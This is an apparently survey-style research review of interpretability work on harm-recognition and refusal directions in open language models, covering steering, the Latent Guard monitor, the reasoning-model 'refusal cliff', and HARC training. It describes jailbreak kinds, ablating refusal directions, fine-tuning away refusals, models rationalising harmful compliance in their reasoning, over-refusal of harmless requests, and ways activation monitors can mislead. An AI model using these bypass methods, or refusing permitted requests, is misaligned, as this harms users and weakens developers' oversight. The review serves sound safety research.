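Zhao and colleagues first added each direction while models were processing harmless instructions. Both caused refusals in Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3, even though the two directions were nearly orthogonal in Llama2, with a cosine of about 0.1. Because the visible effect was the same, the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different replies.

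They therefore turned each instruction into a question about harm. For a cake recipe, they told the model that the user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. "Certainly" is how a model might begin an answer to a request it accepts, while "No" resembles a refusal, so a model that registers harm should answer this question with the word it might otherwise use to accept a request.

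The researchers' slides illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

| Steering | Instruction to make a cake | Could making a cake cause harm? | Could making a bomb cause harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Recipe | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harm direction | Refusal when added | "Certainly" when added | "No" when subtracted |
| Refusal direction added | Refusal | "No" | "No" |

When the researchers added the harm direction, the model refused to give a cake recipe and answered "Certainly" when asked whether making the cake could cause harm. Both responses make sense if the model now represented the cake as harmful, whereas a push towards words of refusal would explain only the first. When the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model denied that making a bomb could cause harm.

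Adding the refusal direction had a different effect. If it also represented harm, the answer about the cake should have changed to "Certainly", but the model kept answering "No". The bomb gives clearer evidence that the direction doesn't represent harm. A stronger harm signal should have left the correct answer, "Certainly", in place, but the model answered "No". The refusal direction seemed to push the model towards "No" whether or not that was correct.

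This result answers the objection about misjudgment. If the template tokens only held a later and sometimes mistaken judgment of harm, pushing along the refusal direction should have changed the model's answers about harm the way pushing along the harm direction did. But the slides show single examples, and the overall result is only a tendency, since Zhao and colleagues write that the model "generally" kept its answer when pushed along the refusal direction.

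Any large push can disturb a model, so a changed answer is better evidence if a push of the same size in a random direction doesn't produce it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated reply inversion on newer models. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in a first test, but none in a second test that used pushes of equal size and included a random direction. In the second test, the harm direction moved the answers towards "safe".

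Reblitz-Richardson therefore relies only on the Qwen result. This means the effect may depend on the model and on the strength of the intervention, but it doesn't refute the original experiments, which used other models.

### Does answering "No" count as refusing?

When the researchers described their work on an online forum, a reader posting as jamies questioned what they meant by refusal. In the first steering experiment, the researchers counted replies that contained phrases such as "Sorry" as refusals. In reply inversion, they counted the answer "No". But a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than refused to. On this view, the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal in reply inversion, which weakens the claim that it controls refusal at all.

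Jiachen Zhao, the paper's first author, confirmed that the refusal rate in reply inversion is the share of "No" answers. Zhao said that the direction is named for its effect, which may be shallower than declining. In Zhao's account, the direction pushes the model towards words that convey refusal, and the context determines which words those are. Zhao hypothesizes that models learn during training to use such words when they refuse.

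jamies then asked what would happen if the prompt did not tell the model to choose between "No" and "Certainly". Zhao expected a mixture, with some replies ignoring the question and declining, and others still amounting to "No".

The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the main conclusion about harm. Whatever "No" means, that conclusion depends on the harm direction producing "Certainly" where the refusal direction does not. The objection matters more for interpreting the refusal direction. A direction that only makes the word "No" more likely would be a poor measure of a disposition to comply, because a model can say "No" while helping, such as when a user asks whether a poison has a noticeable taste.

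The experiment by Wang, Miehling and colleagues makes it unlikely that the refusal direction only controls wording. When an instruction orders a model to refuse, the reply also begins with a phrase like "I cannot assist", yet removing the direction has little effect. Other parts of the model must therefore be able to produce the same words. The refusal direction may be enough to produce them, but necessary only when harm triggers the refusal.

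### How harm leads to refusal

Adding the harm direction makes models refuse, so the harm and refusal signals are not causally independent. The simplest explanation is that the model first registers harm, which then raises the refusal signal. Changing the harm signal would then affect both the model's judgment and its behaviour, while changing the refusal signal would affect only its behaviour, as in the reply-inversion results.

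A disposition to comply is hard to identify because recognition of harm can also predict whether the model helps, and changing that recognition can also change whether it helps. To tell the two apart, researchers need a second measurement that only one of them affects, such as the model's answer to a question about harm.

The link differs greatly between models. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) computed a harm direction with the components most responsible for refusal switched off, to keep the refusal signal out of it. They then added this direction while models processed 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to silence someone. Without steering, a model would suggest politely asking the person to lower their voice, but with the direction added, it might treat the question as a request for help with violence. In a separate test, they added a refusal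 direction while models processed two sets of harmless instructions, none of which the models had refused before.

| Model | Ambiguous prompts interpreted as harmful after a push towards harm | Share of those that the model refused | Harmless instructions refused after a push towards refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% and 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% and 6% |
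| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% and 28% |

In Mistral and Qwen, a harmful interpretation nearly always led to a refusal. In Llama, it usually led to text with a harmful theme and a warning. Wu and colleagues describe this as knowing without acting.

The Llama result is less striking than it seems. It comes from 42 prompts, and the model refused four of them. Half of the 100 prompts asked for narrative writing, and steering made Llama's stories darker, for instance by turning a comical dog into a snarling beast. A menacing story breaks no rule, so the model had no reason to refuse it. Wu and colleagues note that these prompts did not ask for anything forbidden. To show that Llama recognises harm without acting on it, they would have needed prompts that a safety-trained model should refuse if it takes the harmful interpretation.

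The darker stories also suggest that the harm direction might represent harmful subject matter in general, so that adding it changes both what the model writes about and how it interprets the request. The direction would still count as recognition of harm, since it varies with whether a text is harmful, but not as an aim to cause harm. In Mistral and Qwen, pushing towards harm mostly made the models refuse, which is the opposite of what a signal for pursuing harm should do.

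In another test, Wu and colleagues switched off the components responsible for refusal and then pushed the model increasingly hard towards harm. Its output became more toxic, but it never refused. They present this as direct evidence that recognition and refusal are separate. However, a model without those components could hardly refuse for any reason, so the result shows only that recognition of harm acts on refusal through them.

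### What refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson studied the same link starting from refusal, asking what information it depends on. The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests that led the model to opposite moral judgments. The model was OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer also releases versions from different stages of training.

In each pair of requests, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request into the other, which changed both the model's refusal signal and a separate signal for moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much of each change remained when the copied part contained only moral content, meaning information that distinguishes moral from neutral text. With 16 directions of moral content, 66% of the change in judgment remained, but only 24% of the change in refusal. Copying the harm direction alone preserved 33% of the change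 in refusal.

In this model, refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and on other information that has little to do with morality. The model's moral judgment draws on much more of the moral content. However, 42 pairs were too few to establish this difference statistically. OLMo-3 also refuses few harmful requests, only about 17% of the most severe ones in one set.

Llama-3.1-8B again behaved differently. Copying its moral content preserved 85% of the change in refusal and 79% of the change in judgment. Copying the harm direction alone preserved only 59% of the change in refusal, so this model's refusals seem to depend on moral content in general. Removing the refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, but removing random directions made almost no difference. The same removal of the refusal direction in OLMo-3 lowered accuracy only from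 75% to 73%.

This is evidence against a simple chain in which the refusal signal never affects judgment. In some models, refusal and judgment may share so much of their representation that researchers cannot remove one without damaging the other. Moral judgment is broader than recognition of harm, so the drop in Llama doesn't prove the model became worse at recognising harmful requests. But it is a reason to test judgment as well as refusal after every intervention.

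The relationship between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two are most alike around the twelfth layer and nearly at right angles in the late layers. Wu and colleagues computed the directions differently and found them almost opposite in early layers, but they too found little relationship in late ones. A monitor that reads a middle layer may therefore pick up a mixture of harm and refusal, even if the two are easy to separate in later layers.

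The choice of token can have as large an effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from a later token. When both directions came from the end of the instruction and from overlapping sets of prompts, the cosine was 0.98 on a standardised scale. A researcher could argue from the first figure that harm and refusal are almost unrelated, or from the second that they are the same.

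### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, that checks whether the activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

The largest difference the researchers highlight between Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 was on jailbreaks that use persuasion, such as giving the model a seemingly good reason to help. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of these prompts for Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified only 17.8%. Across the different kinds of jailbreak, the researchers describe the two as comparable, with Latent Guard sometimes better.

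The test used prompts that had already succeeded against the model, so Latent Guard was catching requests that the model's own refusals had missed.

The persuasion prompts were all harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The researchers also tested harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, and report that Latent Guard was particularly good at recognising them as harmless. But to compare the two monitors properly, they would need to set both to wrongly block the same share of ordinary traffic.

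Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. This makes sense if many kinds of harm lead to the same refusal. A monitor built from requests about weapons might therefore be much worse at detecting fraud, so developers need examples from every category they want to cover. Later tests will need to measure how well harm signals carry over to new kinds of request.

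### Retraining the model to comply

Steering changes a model only while it is running. Researchers can also separate recognition of harm from refusal by retraining the model and seeing which signal changes. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone with a copy of an open model can fine-tune it to weaken its refusals.

Zhao and colleagues examined models that now accepted harmful instructions after fine-tuning of this kind. The harm signal had barely changed, and the models' activations at the end of the instruction still fell on the harmful side. This is good evidence that the signal doesn't simply follow the model's behaviour. It also means that Latent Guard could keep working after someone has trained the model to comply.

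Zhao and colleagues say on their project page that the refusal signal also changed little. If so, a model can have a refusal signal at the template tokens and still answer, as in the successful PAIR attacks. The fine-tuning may have changed how later parts of the model respond to the signal. A developer who uses that signal to predict refusals would have to check it again after any further training.

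Harm recognition may survive because of the order in which models acquire the two signals. Reblitz-Richardson used different versions of OLMo-3 to follow the model's representations through training, and found that it already represented moral content before any safety training. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after the initial training on text, rotated this representation by about 40 degrees, and later stages barely changed it.

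The refusal direction, by contrast, was mostly new, with a cosine of only 0.155 to its closest equivalent in the earlier model. Safety training therefore seems to add a refusal mechanism to a model that can already tell moral from neutral content. A small amount of further training might disable the mechanism without affecting that earlier ability. The evidence comes from one model, and moral content overlaps only partly with harmful content.

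### What small open models can show about larger ones

Nearly all of these experiments used open models, most with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much more capable, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on them.

Some of the findings hold in larger models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families and extended their analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. There is evidence from fewer models that the two directions affect a model's judgment differently. Reply inversion has worked in the models Zhao and colleagues used and in Qwen2.5-14B, but its result in Llama-3.1-8B did not hold up under a stricter test.

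Experiments on small models can show that recognizing harm and refusing don't always go together. One convincing case is enough, and the cases from Qwen are fairly convincing. But these experiments can't show how often the two diverge in a larger model, or which layer and token a monitor should check. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size but respond very differently to the same kind of intervention, so it would be unwise to assume that either is a good guide to a model many times larger.

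These experiments treat a reply as either a refusal or an answer, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers to some risky requests. Such a model can recognise harm and respond by leaving out the dangerous details, so a single direction between refusing and complying may describe its behaviour poorly.

Developers can run these tests on their own models, because they have the activations. They would need to compare each push with a random one of the same size, measure the model's judgment of harm as well as its refusals, and repeat the tests after further training. They would also need to examine activations after the prompt, because a reasoning model writes at length before it answers and may not settle whether to help until well after the last template token.

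## Following both signals through reasoning and response

A *reasoning model* writes out its thinking before it answers. Asked about the uncle's tea, it might write several paragraphs about plants, the law and what the user might want, then a marker that closes the reasoning, then the reply. Recognition of harm and the disposition to comply can appear, change or fade at any point in this sequence. If a monitor takes only one reading, the result therefore depends on when each signal forms and how long it lasts.

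### Before the model writes anything

Recognition of harm seems to form early. Reblitz-Richardson measured the harm signal in GPT-OSS-20B at the end of the instruction, before the model had written any reasoning, and found that the averages for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart.

*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing of concern and refusal in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The study used a *verbalizer*, a second model that turns an activation into a short text description. Its developers trained it alongside another model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description, so the description has to carry information about the activation. A judge model then labelled the description at each token as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

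Gemma received 20 harmful medical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 harmless ones. It refused 14 of the harmful requests and answered six. While Gemma was still reading, concern appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse and for none of the harmless ones. Concern also appeared for the harmful requests it went on to answer, so it did not predict whether Gemma would refuse. Explicit refusal appeared during reading for only five of the 14 refused requests. Once Gemma began to reply, explicit refusal appeared for all 14 and for none of the six it answered.

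Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse forms only as the model writes. This conclusion is too strong for a model that answers directly. Gemma always chose its most probable next token, so the activation at the end of the input already determined whether the reply opened with a refusal. The verbalizer read only one of Gemma's 62 layers, so it may have missed a commitment that formed in a later one. Its descriptions during the reply could also reflect the refusal that Gemma had just written. These problems affect the finding about concern less, but that finding comes from 40 requests, and a verbalizer can add information that the model it reads lacks.

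### Fixing the reasoning and resampling the answer

In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse or comply can form much later. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for this decision without reading activations. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five separate reasoning traces per prompt and five replies per trace. A judge model scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance.

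If a model decides before it starts to reason, its decision should not depend on which piece of reasoning it writes. If it decides during the reasoning, replies that follow the same piece should agree more than replies to the prompt overall. Suppose a prompt leads to two pieces of reasoning, each followed by the same number of replies, and the replies all score 0 after one and 1 after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the replies and zero within each group.

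The table shows the average standard deviations. Three of the models are *distilled*, meaning their developers trained them to imitate a larger model's output.

| Model | Spread with only the prompt fixed | Spread with the reasoning fixed too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | 0.105 | 0.065 |
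| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Once GPT-OSS-20B has written its reasoning, the outcome is almost certain. In the two DeepSeek models, about half of the spread in outcomes remains at that point. Some of that is variation in how detailed the answers are, but some may be because the models can still either help or refuse after they stop reasoning.

These averages overstate the effect, because five replies tend to look more alike than 25 even when the reasoning makes no difference. If a model complied with a prompt one time in ten regardless of its reasoning, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 replies and 0.17 for five, a drop of nearly 40%, which is as large as the one for Qwen3-8B. Individual prompts give stronger evidence. When the distilled Llama model received a request about identity theft, its five pieces of reasoning led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0,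 and replies that followed the same reasoning all received the same score. All four models showed this pattern on some prompts.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 such prompts for each of two models, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, a single sentence often settled the outcome. The average score was 0.98 when the reasoning on identity theft began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might" commit it, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. The same sentences had similar effects in the Qwen model, which was distilled from the same larger model.

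In other examples too, openings that described a user making a request nearly always led to refusal, while openings that treated the task as the model's own often led to compliance. Both identity-theft openings name the crime, so mentioning harm doesn't explain the difference.

GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually over its reasoning. This might be because OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies, but the prompts could also explain it. The published examples for this model are mostly borderline, such as a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. On requests like that, the model may be working out whether there is any harm, as well as whether to refuse.

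### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside reasoning models between the reasoning and the reply. They trained a linear probe on final-layer activations at the last token of the sequence that closes the reasoning. The probe learned to distinguish refusals of requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, from answers to harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. It classified more than 95% of the held-out examples correctly.

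The researchers then applied this probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score. In models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose gradually and then leveled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the reply, a drop called the *refusal cliff*. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on the safety tests, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

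To find the cause, Yin and colleagues examined the *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. They ran the probe on each head's output separately to see whether that head raised or lowered the score. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered it. When the researchers switched off about 3% of the heads, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell below 10%. For the two distilled DeepSeek models, that share had been about 32% on one set of prompts.

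This suggests that those heads help produce the harmful answers. However, the researchers measured the effect by the drop in harmful answers, and a model that refused everything would also show that drop. They acknowledge that switching off heads can damage other abilities, and that switching off too many can make the output collapse.

The paper recommends a different remedy, training the model on the examples where the cliff is steepest, meaning those with the largest drop from the plateau score to the final score. Training on 700 of about 40,000 examples reduced harmful answers from 32% to 5% in the distilled Llama model and from 31% to 3% in the Qwen model. Training on the full set reduced the rates to 2.5% and 1%. A model that could not recognise harmful requests would probably need more than 700 examples to learn to do so, so this result fits the idea that the models could already recognise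 them.

### What the plateau measures

Yin and colleagues describe the plateau both as recognition that the prompt is harmful and as an intention to refuse. Their probe cannot distinguish the two, because harm and refusal always occurred together in its training data. A model could still produce a high plateau if it recognised the poisoning in the question about the uncle but was always going to name a plant.

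During the plateau, the score is better described as recognition of harm than as a disposition to comply. A disposition to comply has to predict what the model does, but the score is about as high in models that go on to help as in models that refuse.

If the model still recognizes harm at the end, something besides recognition must explain the drop. The plan to refuse may have collapsed, as the researchers believe. Or the probe may measure different things at different tokens, because it was trained only at the end of the reasoning. In the middle of the reasoning, an activation can reflect words the model has just written, such as "illegal" or "dangerous", while the closing tokens are always the same. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that decide when to stay silent, similarly warns that a probe that reads activations after the reasoning may pick up information copied from the text,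 which the model did not necessarily have before it started to write.

The labels may also have narrowed what the probe learned. Yin and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared near the beginning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar phrase list with human labels on 50 replies from the distilled Llama model. The list produced no false positives but caught only 36% of the refusals. Reasoning models often decline by explaining why a question is sensitive, without apologising. A probe trained on these labels might give a low score to a model that is about to decline in that way, making some cliffs look steeper than they are.

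Yamaguchi and colleagues used better labels to compute their own refusal directions. They compared reasoning that always led to refusal with reasoning that always led to compliance. Both sets included harmful and borderline prompts, and the same prompt could appear in both with different reasoning. A probe trained on sets like these couldn't succeed just by detecting harm in the request. If it also showed a plateau followed by a drop, the case that the model lost an intention to refuse would be much stronger.

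### An earlier drop in the same models

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead locate the failure at the start of the reasoning. They compared distilled DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. For each pair, they projected both models' activations onto refusal vectors taken from the chat model. The projections were fairly similar while the models read a harmful prompt. At the first token they wrote, the chat model's refusal signal stayed strong, but the reasoning model's fell sharply.

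Chat models and reasoning models are hard to compare directly at the first token. A chat model's first token begins its reply, which is often an apology when the request is harmful, while a reasoning model's first token begins its thinking. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the reasoning models nearly always began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. A weak refusal signal at that point may mean only that the model isn't about to apologise yet.

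Their interventions are stronger evidence that the first token matters. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" cut the rate of harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the Qwen model. This agrees with the resampling result that one opening sentence can determine the outcome. But a longer opening, "Let's think about safety first", raised over-refusal from 5% to 22% in the Llama model and from 13% to 38% in the Qwen model.

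The researchers also trained a single artificial token that is added to the end of the prompt. In the Llama model, it cut harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 37% to 2%, but on one set of jailbreaks it only cut them from 51% to 23%. They suggest that many jailbreaks work earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. If so, pushing the model harder towards refusal can't fully make up for its failure to recognize harm.

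Both studies include the same distilled Llama and Qwen models, yet one finds a high score during the reasoning and the other finds a collapse at the first reasoning token. They probably measure different states. One plausible explanation is that the probe behind the refusal cliff mainly tracks harm in the request and the reasoning, while the vectors from the chat model track readiness to start a refusal. Researchers could test this by applying both measures to the same transcripts.

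Studies of decisions other than refusal suggest that when a model decides depends on the model and the task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from the activations, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. In *Why2Speak*, a probe for the decision to stay silent did little better than a text-only baseline for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, but reached 0.976 at the end. A developer would therefore have to measure the timing for refusals in the particular model.

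### Refusal in the text as well as the activations

A reasoning model reads its own reasoning as it writes the reply, so part of its willingness to comply can be stored in that reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning.

| Steering away from refusal | Reasoning | Requests the model then answered |
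| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% to 43% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

When the researchers kept the model's original reasoning, which supported refusal, steering had less than half of its usual effect. When they copied reasoning written under steering into an unsteered model, that model answered nearly half of the requests. The activations and the text each influenced the outcome, but neither fully determined it.

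This helps explain an apparent conflict with the refusal cliff. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made models refuse more, whereas removing it in the steering experiment made the model refuse less. The reasoning probably supported answering in the first case and refusing in the second, since their models were prone to answer harmful requests, while the steering experiment used only requests that the model had refused.

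A model may also explain harm away in its reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes a failure in which a model correctly identifies the risk, then assumes an innocent purpose, such as education or self-defence, and gives an answer that could still be misused. Yamaguchi and colleagues produced a similar failure by removing a refusal direction from GPT-OSS-20B. When asked about equipping an illegal drug laboratory, the altered model noted that the wording suggested secrecy, speculated that the user might be a scientist, and helped.

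It is hard to know whether an innocent explanation in a model's reasoning causes its decision or follows it. When Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to change a model's decision about a tool, the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it. A monitor therefore shouldn't treat an innocent explanation as proof that the model failed to recognize harm.

Even within the activations, a refusal direction computed at one stage may not apply well to another. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that directions computed at the end of the prompt had little in common with those computed during the reasoning. Removing either kind made all four reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Removing the direction from the reasoning also usually lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests, by 5% to 30%.

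### Recognition while the reply is under way

Chua and colleagues followed both signals into the reply itself, in chat models that do not reason first. They already had a harm direction and a refusal direction for the prompt. To get a matching pair for the reply, they averaged activations over its first 32 tokens and compared three kinds of text: answers to harmless prompts (B), harmful answers (H) and refusals (R). Since the models normally refused the harmful prompts, the researchers obtained the harmful answers by removing the prompt's refusal direction. Up to length, the new directions are

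v_harm = H − B

v_refusal = R − H

The refusal direction for the reply therefore comes from comparing two responses to harmful prompts. This improves on the refusal direction for the prompt, where harm and refusal always occurred together.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions for the prompt and the reply largely overlap at layer 12. By layer 27, the two harm directions still resemble each other, as do the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal have become nearly independent. This pattern is weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where the harm directions for the prompt and the reply have a cosine of only 0.31 at layer 27. Its harm and refusal directions for the reply have a cosine of 0.69, compared with 0.27 in Llama, so a monitor that reads the reply would have much more difficulty separating the two signals in Qwen.

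The formula for one direction adds H and the formula for the other subtracts it, so the cosine between the two directions is positive only if refusals lie further along the harm direction than harmful answers do. On a single line, for example, harmless answers might be at 0, harmful answers at 1 and refusals at 2. If the published cosines keep their signs, a monitor using this harm direction would on average score a refusal to help the poisoner higher than an answer naming the plant. Developers would need to check for this before using the direction to block replies.

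The main finding is that the model's recognition of harm can return after a jailbreak has suppressed it in the prompt. Once the model was writing a harmful answer to a reworded request, the harm signal was about as strong as in other harmful answers. When the request was disguised as code, a moderate harm signal appeared in the reply. A monitor that checked the reply as well as the prompt would have a second chance to catch these requests.

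It is uncertain how good that chance is. The published comparison measures each kind of jailbreak at the token position where its signal peaks, and a monitor would not know that position in advance. Also, the harmless replies came from ordinary conversations, so the direction may partly reflect dangerous subject matter.

Other work suggests that the signal is real but may be short-lived. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) interrupts a model mid-reply and measures how likely it is to call its own text illegal and unethical. The check works best immediately after the unsafe content and much less well later. Hauke and colleagues, by contrast, found signs of concern throughout the reply in the six cases where Gemma answered a harmful medical request. Until researchers resolve this difference, it would be safer for a monitor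 to score the reply continuously and keep the highest score than to wait for the end.

### When a refusal signal accompanies a harmful answer

Chua and colleagues write that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but the reworded requests that succeeded against Llama left that direction active.

The researchers suggest that rewording makes a request resemble educational or safety-minded writing, which could explain why its harm signal falls below that of ordinary harmless prompts. It isn't obvious why the refusal signal stays high. Perhaps the refusal direction also responds to features that reworded requests share with ordinary harmful prompts.

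Selection could also be responsible, because the researchers plotted only successful jailbreaks. If rewording usually produced a strong refusal signal and usually failed, the successes might be cases where something else outweighed the signal. Comparing successful and failed rewordings would show whether the signal predicts which ones succeed.

The same puzzle appears in the reply, where Llama's refusal signal was strong again while it wrote harmful answers to reworded requests or to requests that gave it a persona. Chua and colleagues think the signal comes too late to change the reply's course. That is plausible, since the steering experiment with copied reasoning showed that existing text can pull a model strongly towards compliance. But a signal that stays high while the model is helping does not measure its disposition to comply at that moment. A developer who took a strong refusal signal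 to mean that a request was being handled safely would miss these cases.

### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues responded by training models so that the harm and refusal signals activate together. Their method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds adjustable weights equal to about 1% of the original model's size.

For each training prompt, p_harm is the cosine between the harm direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and p_refusal is the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the template token after it. The penalty on a harmful prompt is

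L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where m is a target of 0.5. On a harmless prompt it is

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refusal)

Suppose a harmful prompt gives the model a persona, and the cosines p_harm and p_refusal are 0.4 and −0.1. The penalty is the sum of each cosine's shortfall from 0.5, which is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and most of it comes from the missing refusal signal. A second penalty of the same form applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using the other two directions.

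The complete loss is

L = L_prompt + L_reply + 10 L_preserve + L_refuse

L_preserve penalises changes to the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts, and L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful prompts. The method applies the coupling penalties in the two to four layers where harm and refusal are most distinct. It recomputes the directions every 200 steps and blends the new ones with the old.

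The loss does not make refusal depend on harm, because each penalty is a sum and training can reduce either term without affecting the other. The researchers acknowledge that the coupling arises indirectly, from raising both signals on the same prompts and repeatedly recomputing the directions.

The results are strong, with one exception. The table shows scores for attack success before and after training.

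| Kind of jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | 0.470 to 0.060 | 0.748 to 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 to 0.010 | 0.728 to 0.040 |
| Layers of fiction | 0.245 to 0.010 | 0.637 to 0.010 |
| Disguise as code | 0.350 to 0.290 | 0.417 to 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 to 0.092 | 0.632 to 0.133 |

The averages fell by factors of 4.67 and 4.75. In Llama, the average for the first three kinds fell by a factor of about 17, while the average for requests disguised as code barely changed. Chua and colleagues explain that these coded requests hardly activate either direction, so training has little to strengthen.

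The paper's attack success rates are average ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted 1 from the average and divided by 4. A score of 0.25 could mean that every reply received a 2, for a warning or some general information, or that a quarter of the replies complied fully and the rest were refusals. On the 1-to-5 scale, Llama's average rating fell from about 2.7 to 1.4.

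HARC also reduced refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. A rival method reached an even lower attack score in Qwen, 0.019, but refused every harmless request in the test. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, HARC cut attack scores sharply, but both models refused more harmless requests than before. On a second test of harmless requests, Qwen's refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

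Some of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. On three of the four kinds of jailbreak, the original Llama averaged 0.492, and training it without the coupling penalties lowered this to 0.233. Full HARC, which adds the penalties, roughly halved that to 0.120. Coupling only the prompt or only the reply worked about as well against attacks in Llama, and in Qwen coupling only the prompt worked slightly better than coupling both. The argument for coupling both is mainly that it reduces over-refusal. Compared with coupling only the prompt, it led to about one fewer unnecessary refusal per 250 requests in Llama and eight fewer per 250 in Qwen.

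Anyone who can retrain the model can also undo the coupling, and about 160 harmful examples were enough.

### What coupling does to a monitor

HARC removes the separation between harm and refusal that some monitors would rely on. After training, the harm and refusal directions became much more similar in the layers that HARC targeted and in later layers. In the reply, the representations of ordinary harmful requests, persona jailbreaks and reworded requests all moved onto a single line, along which harm and refusal rise together.

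Suppose a monitor reads both signals at the same token, and a harmless request has an activation of 5 along the refusal direction and nothing else. If the two directions are at right angles, the harm reading is 0, and the monitor correctly identifies an over-refusal. If training raises the cosine between them to 0.8, the harm reading becomes 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the monitor mistakes the over-refusal for a correct refusal of a harmful request.

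A developer looking for requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway would face a similar problem. Coupling is meant to reduce the number of these requests, so if it succeeds, there are fewer to find. The remaining failures would probably resemble the coded requests, for which both signals stay close to those of harmless prompts. A harm monitor would then mostly flag requests the model already refuses, and would miss the harmful ones it answers.

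A model that refuses more harmful requests is safer even if its monitor becomes less informative, so this isn't a reason to avoid coupling. But a developer should retest the monitor on requests that the retrained model answers before counting the model's refusals and the monitor as independent protections. The monitor could also read layers before the ones that HARC changes, where the directions hardly moved. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves only a narrow band, because harm and refusal become fairly distinct at about layer 20 and HARC changes layers 25 to 28. The developer could also run the monitor on a copy of the original model, which would preserve the separation but require a second model to process every request.

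## Tests on unfamiliar requests: does the harm signal track harm?

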